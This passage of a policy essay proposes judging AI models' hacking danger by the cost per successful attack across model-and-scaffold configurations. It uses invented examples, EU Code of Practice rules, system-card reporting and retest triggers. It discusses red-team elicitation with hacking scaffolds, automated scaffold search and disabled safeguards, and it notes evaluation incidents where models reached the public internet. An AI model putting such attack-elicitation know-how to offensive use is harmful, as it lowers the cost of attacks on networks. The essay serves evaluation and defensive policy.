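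Without a minimum success rate r, a single lucky or false success could set off an alarm. A 1% success rate can still be dangerous when attempts cost a dollar, but an attacker who fails that often needs targets that allow many failed attempts. The example sets r at 5% of 100 runs. For a copied file of encrypted passwords, which allows unlimited attempts, r can be much lower, provided the evaluator does enough runs to see several successes.

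### Six invented configurations

This table compares the cost rule with two simpler methods. The first is the EU's training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The second is a single-budget test that gives each model 10 million tokens in a plain scaffold and flags any model that succeeds at least half the time. The cost rule uses 100 runs of each configuration, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

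| Configuration | Training operations | Single-budget test of the model | Success rate in 100 runs | Cost per run | Cost per success | Methods that flag it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: new flagship, plain scaffold | 3 × 10^26 | 60% | 95% | $38 | $40 | All three |
| B: last year's flagship, plain scaffold | 10^26 | 5% | 20% | $160 | $800 | Compute threshold |
| C: small open-weight model, plain scaffold | 4 × 10^24 | 1% | 2% | $5 | $250 | None |
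| D: same model as C, hacking scaffold | 4 × 10^24 | 1% | 20% | $6 | $30 | Cost rule |
| E: second open-weight model, scaffold from an automated search | 8 × 10^24 | 2% | 40% | $4 | $10 | Cost rule |
| F: third open-weight model, plain scaffold | 6 × 10^24 | 1% | 6% | $45 | $750 | None |

Only the cost rule flags D, which breaks in for $30. C uses the same model, so a policy based on the model alone would have to treat C and D alike. C needs more runs before anyone can clear it, because two successes in 100 are compatible with a cost per success anywhere from about $70 to $2,000.

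The compute threshold flags B, which is too expensive for an attacker with $100. The criminal group in the earlier example has $500 per target, so its line would be $2,500, and the cost rule would flag both B and F.

E is a false alarm. Its scaffold contained notes on a flaw that the practice networks and the test network shared by accident, and that real networks don't have. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar case from a real test, in which the model received a description of one browser flaw, failed to exploit it, and succeeded by recalling a different flaw from its training. To catch such cases, the evaluator should read the successful runs and repeat the test on a fresh network before issuing a warning. The evaluator can withdraw the alarm about E after spending about $1,500 on runs without a success, which is enough to rule out a cost per success below $500.

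F should have triggered a warning but didn't. Two months after the test, an outsider publishes a scaffold in which the same model succeeds 30% of the time at $18 per run, or $60 per success. That is less than a twelfth of the evaluator's cost per success, and the margin allowed for only a fivefold drop. A margin of eight would have flagged F, but also B.

Applied to AISI's real results on Zero Energy, the rule would flag GPT-6.2 Astra, at a median of $168 per run, and GPT-6 Astra, at $429. Without the margin, it would flag neither. Engadget quotes AISI as saying that the models can probably do more than AISI has shown, which supports having a margin. But AISI had switched off the safeguards, so the warning would be about someone who gets past them or a future open-weight model that has none.

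### When to test again

These retest triggers are also proposals.

| Event | What the evaluator does | Example from the table |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut | Multiplies the recorded token counts by the new prices, and reruns any configuration that comes near the line | A cut of one-third brings F down to $500 |
| New scaffold | Runs it with the cheapest models and with any model that came close to a warning | F's model in the outsider's scaffold |
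| New open-weight model | Runs it in the best scaffolds from the previous round, with and without retries | A newcomer in D's scaffold |
| Better search method | Repeats the search on practice tasks and tests the winner on fresh ones | A new search for C's model |

A successor model calls for new runs, even if its developer presents it as a minor update, because list prices alone don't show how much the cost of a task has changed. GPT-6.2 Astra's input and output tokens cost only 20% less than its predecessor's, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored higher at less than a third of the cost on two benchmarks, one of office work and one of scientific work, partly because it used fewer tokens. Repricing the old runs would have missed most of that fall in cost.

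### What the EU Code of Practice already asks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text with a statement from the chairs who drafted it, who assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

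The chapter's appendix on elicitation comes close to requiring tests of whole configurations. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning the model and adapting the inference budget, scaffold and tools. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. They must also test the model in the way they expect others to use it, including with scaffolds known to be used with similar models. Evaluation teams must have enough computing budget for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find the bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

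Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared this appendix with the published practices of eight developers. It found that developers had adapted budgets in some cases, including by using flexible token limits in hacking tests and reporting results over five attempts in tests related to biological and chemical weapons.

The Code covers the harmful task and the margin in the proposed rule, but not the cost. Developers must write risk scenarios and define measurable levels of capability. They must also add a safety margin for weak elicitation and later improvements, though the Code doesn't specify its size. The Code does set a budget for one kind of attacker, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. However, that definition is in the rules on protecting models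 from theft. A developer who used it for misuse tests would be preparing for a far richer attacker than the individual with $100.

The Code's retest triggers are broader than those in most company policies. A developer must repeat the full risk assessment if there are reasonable grounds to think that its case for releasing the model no longer holds. Examples include new tools, more inference compute, new ways of building the model into other systems, and better evaluation methods. These cover new scaffolds and, arguably, better search methods, as long as the developer hears of them. The Code also suggests watching software repositories and public forums, where a new scaffold would probably appear first.

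The examples don't mention price cuts, but a developer could add them without any change to the Code. Each risk report must state the conditions under which its justification would fail. One such condition might be that the cost per success on the developer's network test falls below $500. The most capable models generally need an updated report every six months anyway, which is the interval assumed in the margin above.

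One exemption in the Code could let cheap models avoid outside evaluation. A developer may skip it if a new model scores no higher than an already assessed one on lightweight benchmarks and nothing else suggests a materially greater risk. Models with similar scores can differ greatly in price, as DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did in AISI's hacking tests. The Code doesn't specify whether a much lower price counts as a greater risk.

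### What developers report about cost

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, usually omit costs. When Irregular proposed cost per success as a metric in December 2025, it could name only two exceptions. One was Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave the average cost per trial and per successful trial on a hacking benchmark. The other was OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2-Codex.

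OpenAI nevertheless judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below its "High" threshold for hacking, because the model was not consistent enough. In the company's view, even occasional mistakes rule out the large-scale operations that the threshold describes. The cost figures weaken that argument. In the tests of evading detection, the model failed about half the time, but a success still cost only about $18, which an attacker with many targets could afford. Better reasons for OpenAI's judgement are that mistakes can expose an attacker and that the model solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios.

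The GPT-6 Astra card gives Irregular's estimate that a success cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming equal token prices. If Astra's tokens cost twice as much as Sol's, the saving would fall from about two-thirds to about one-third. The card gives no dollar figure for a success, so readers can't compare the result with an attacker's budget. OpenAI considers whether the model reduces the cost of an attack, for small operations as well as well-funded ones. But its "Critical" threshold, which Astra was the first of its models to reach, depends on what the model can do and doesn't include a cost limit. In one supporting test, for which the card gives no cost, Astra used up to 64 helper agents and took 29 hours to break into a browser, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

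In a post on exploit tests, Anthropic reports spending alongside the results. Every model ran in the same scaffold with a limit of 300 turns. In one version, the scaffold warned models near the limit and encouraged those that stopped early to continue. Giving every model the same turn limit does not make their costs equal, but readers can see what each result cost.

Developers sometimes consider their cheaper models too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the lower-cost Terra and Luna as "High" capability in hacking and biology, the same level as the flagship Sol.

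### Who could run the tests

Nobody owns configuration D as a whole. One company trained the model, someone else wrote the scaffold, a third party may host the model, and the attacker supplies the money. The model's developer can test it without safeguards, but has little reason to test it in every scaffold that outsiders write or to test a competitor's model.

Hosting companies know the prices and can partly see how customers use a model. Ansari discusses a proposal by Heim and colleagues that these companies act as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. But inspecting individual requests raises privacy problems, and a host can't monitor a model that runs on someone's own machine.

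Government institutes seem best placed to run the tests. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, already compare models from different developers, and they can download open-weight models without needing permission. Under the proposal, they would choose the tasks and configurations, developers would provide versions without safeguards, and hosts would report prices. The EU Code already calls for developers to give independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, with some exceptions.

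The tests themselves can cause harm. OpenAI describes incidents in two outside evaluations of AI models. In one, AISI had left internet access on and hacking filters off to imitate a real attacker. In the other, a configuration mistake gave models in a test run by Irregular access to the public internet. A search over hundreds of hacking configurations would create many more chances for such mistakes, so it should take place in a few well-isolated facilities.

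### Objections to acting on cost results

Testing 20 models in 20 scaffolds at five budgets means 2,000 configurations, but one set of long runs gives approximate results for all the smaller budgets, as in the success curves of McFadyen and colleagues. That leaves 400 configurations, and ten runs of each at $5 a run would cost $20,000. This first round would catch about 89% of the configurations that succeed in one run out of five, but only about 40% of those that succeed in one out of twenty. That is enough for issuing warnings, since a single working configuration justifies one, but not for declaring a model safe, because the cheapest dangerous configuration may be one that nobody tried.

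Prices also change quickly, so old cost estimates become unreliable. Regularly repricing the recorded tokens keeps the estimates current. The dollar threshold stays valid because an individual with $100 still has $100 after a price cut.

A cheap success may add little to what attackers can already do. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 had already discovered the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, at a similar or slightly lower cost per success, so defenders would have learned very little from a second warning. Similarly, the EU Code exempts developers from its rules on protecting a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one.

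The evaluator can deal with this by recording beside each result the cheapest alternative known at a fixed date, whether that is another AI system, a ready-made tool or a hired hacker. If evaluators compared each model only with the one before it, five releases in a row could each cut costs by 40% without causing concern, although together they would make an attack 13 times cheaper. With a fixed comparison, the objection still applies to some warnings, but no longer to one about a configuration that cuts the cost of an attack from $100,000 to $1,000.

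Publishing a warning could help the attackers it warns about. Current practice partly addresses this. In the Astra card, OpenAI withheld product names, detailed configurations and how the exploits worked. The Code lets developers remove sensitive details from public summaries and delay an outside evaluator's publication for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases. Like the leaderboard proposed earlier, a public warning could give the task and a price range such as "under $500" but keep the scaffold private. Attackers could still learn that a search is worth paying for, but that risk seems smaller than the risk of leaving defenders uninformed.

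The last objection is that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. The Code's remedies include withdrawal and recall, but these don't affect copies that people have already downloaded. The Code also suggests holding back the parameters at first, which works only before release. An early test could have caught D if its scaffold already existed, but not F, whose scaffold appeared later, so the objection stands for models like F.

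A warning can still help defenders prepare. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to fix known flaws within hours, according to Fakti.bg. Engadget reports that the centre also advised them to take old systems offline and to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. AISI thinks open-weight models may catch up with the closed ones in 2027. If they do, defenders will have had between one month and a little over a year from the warning to act before anyone can download a model that does the same.
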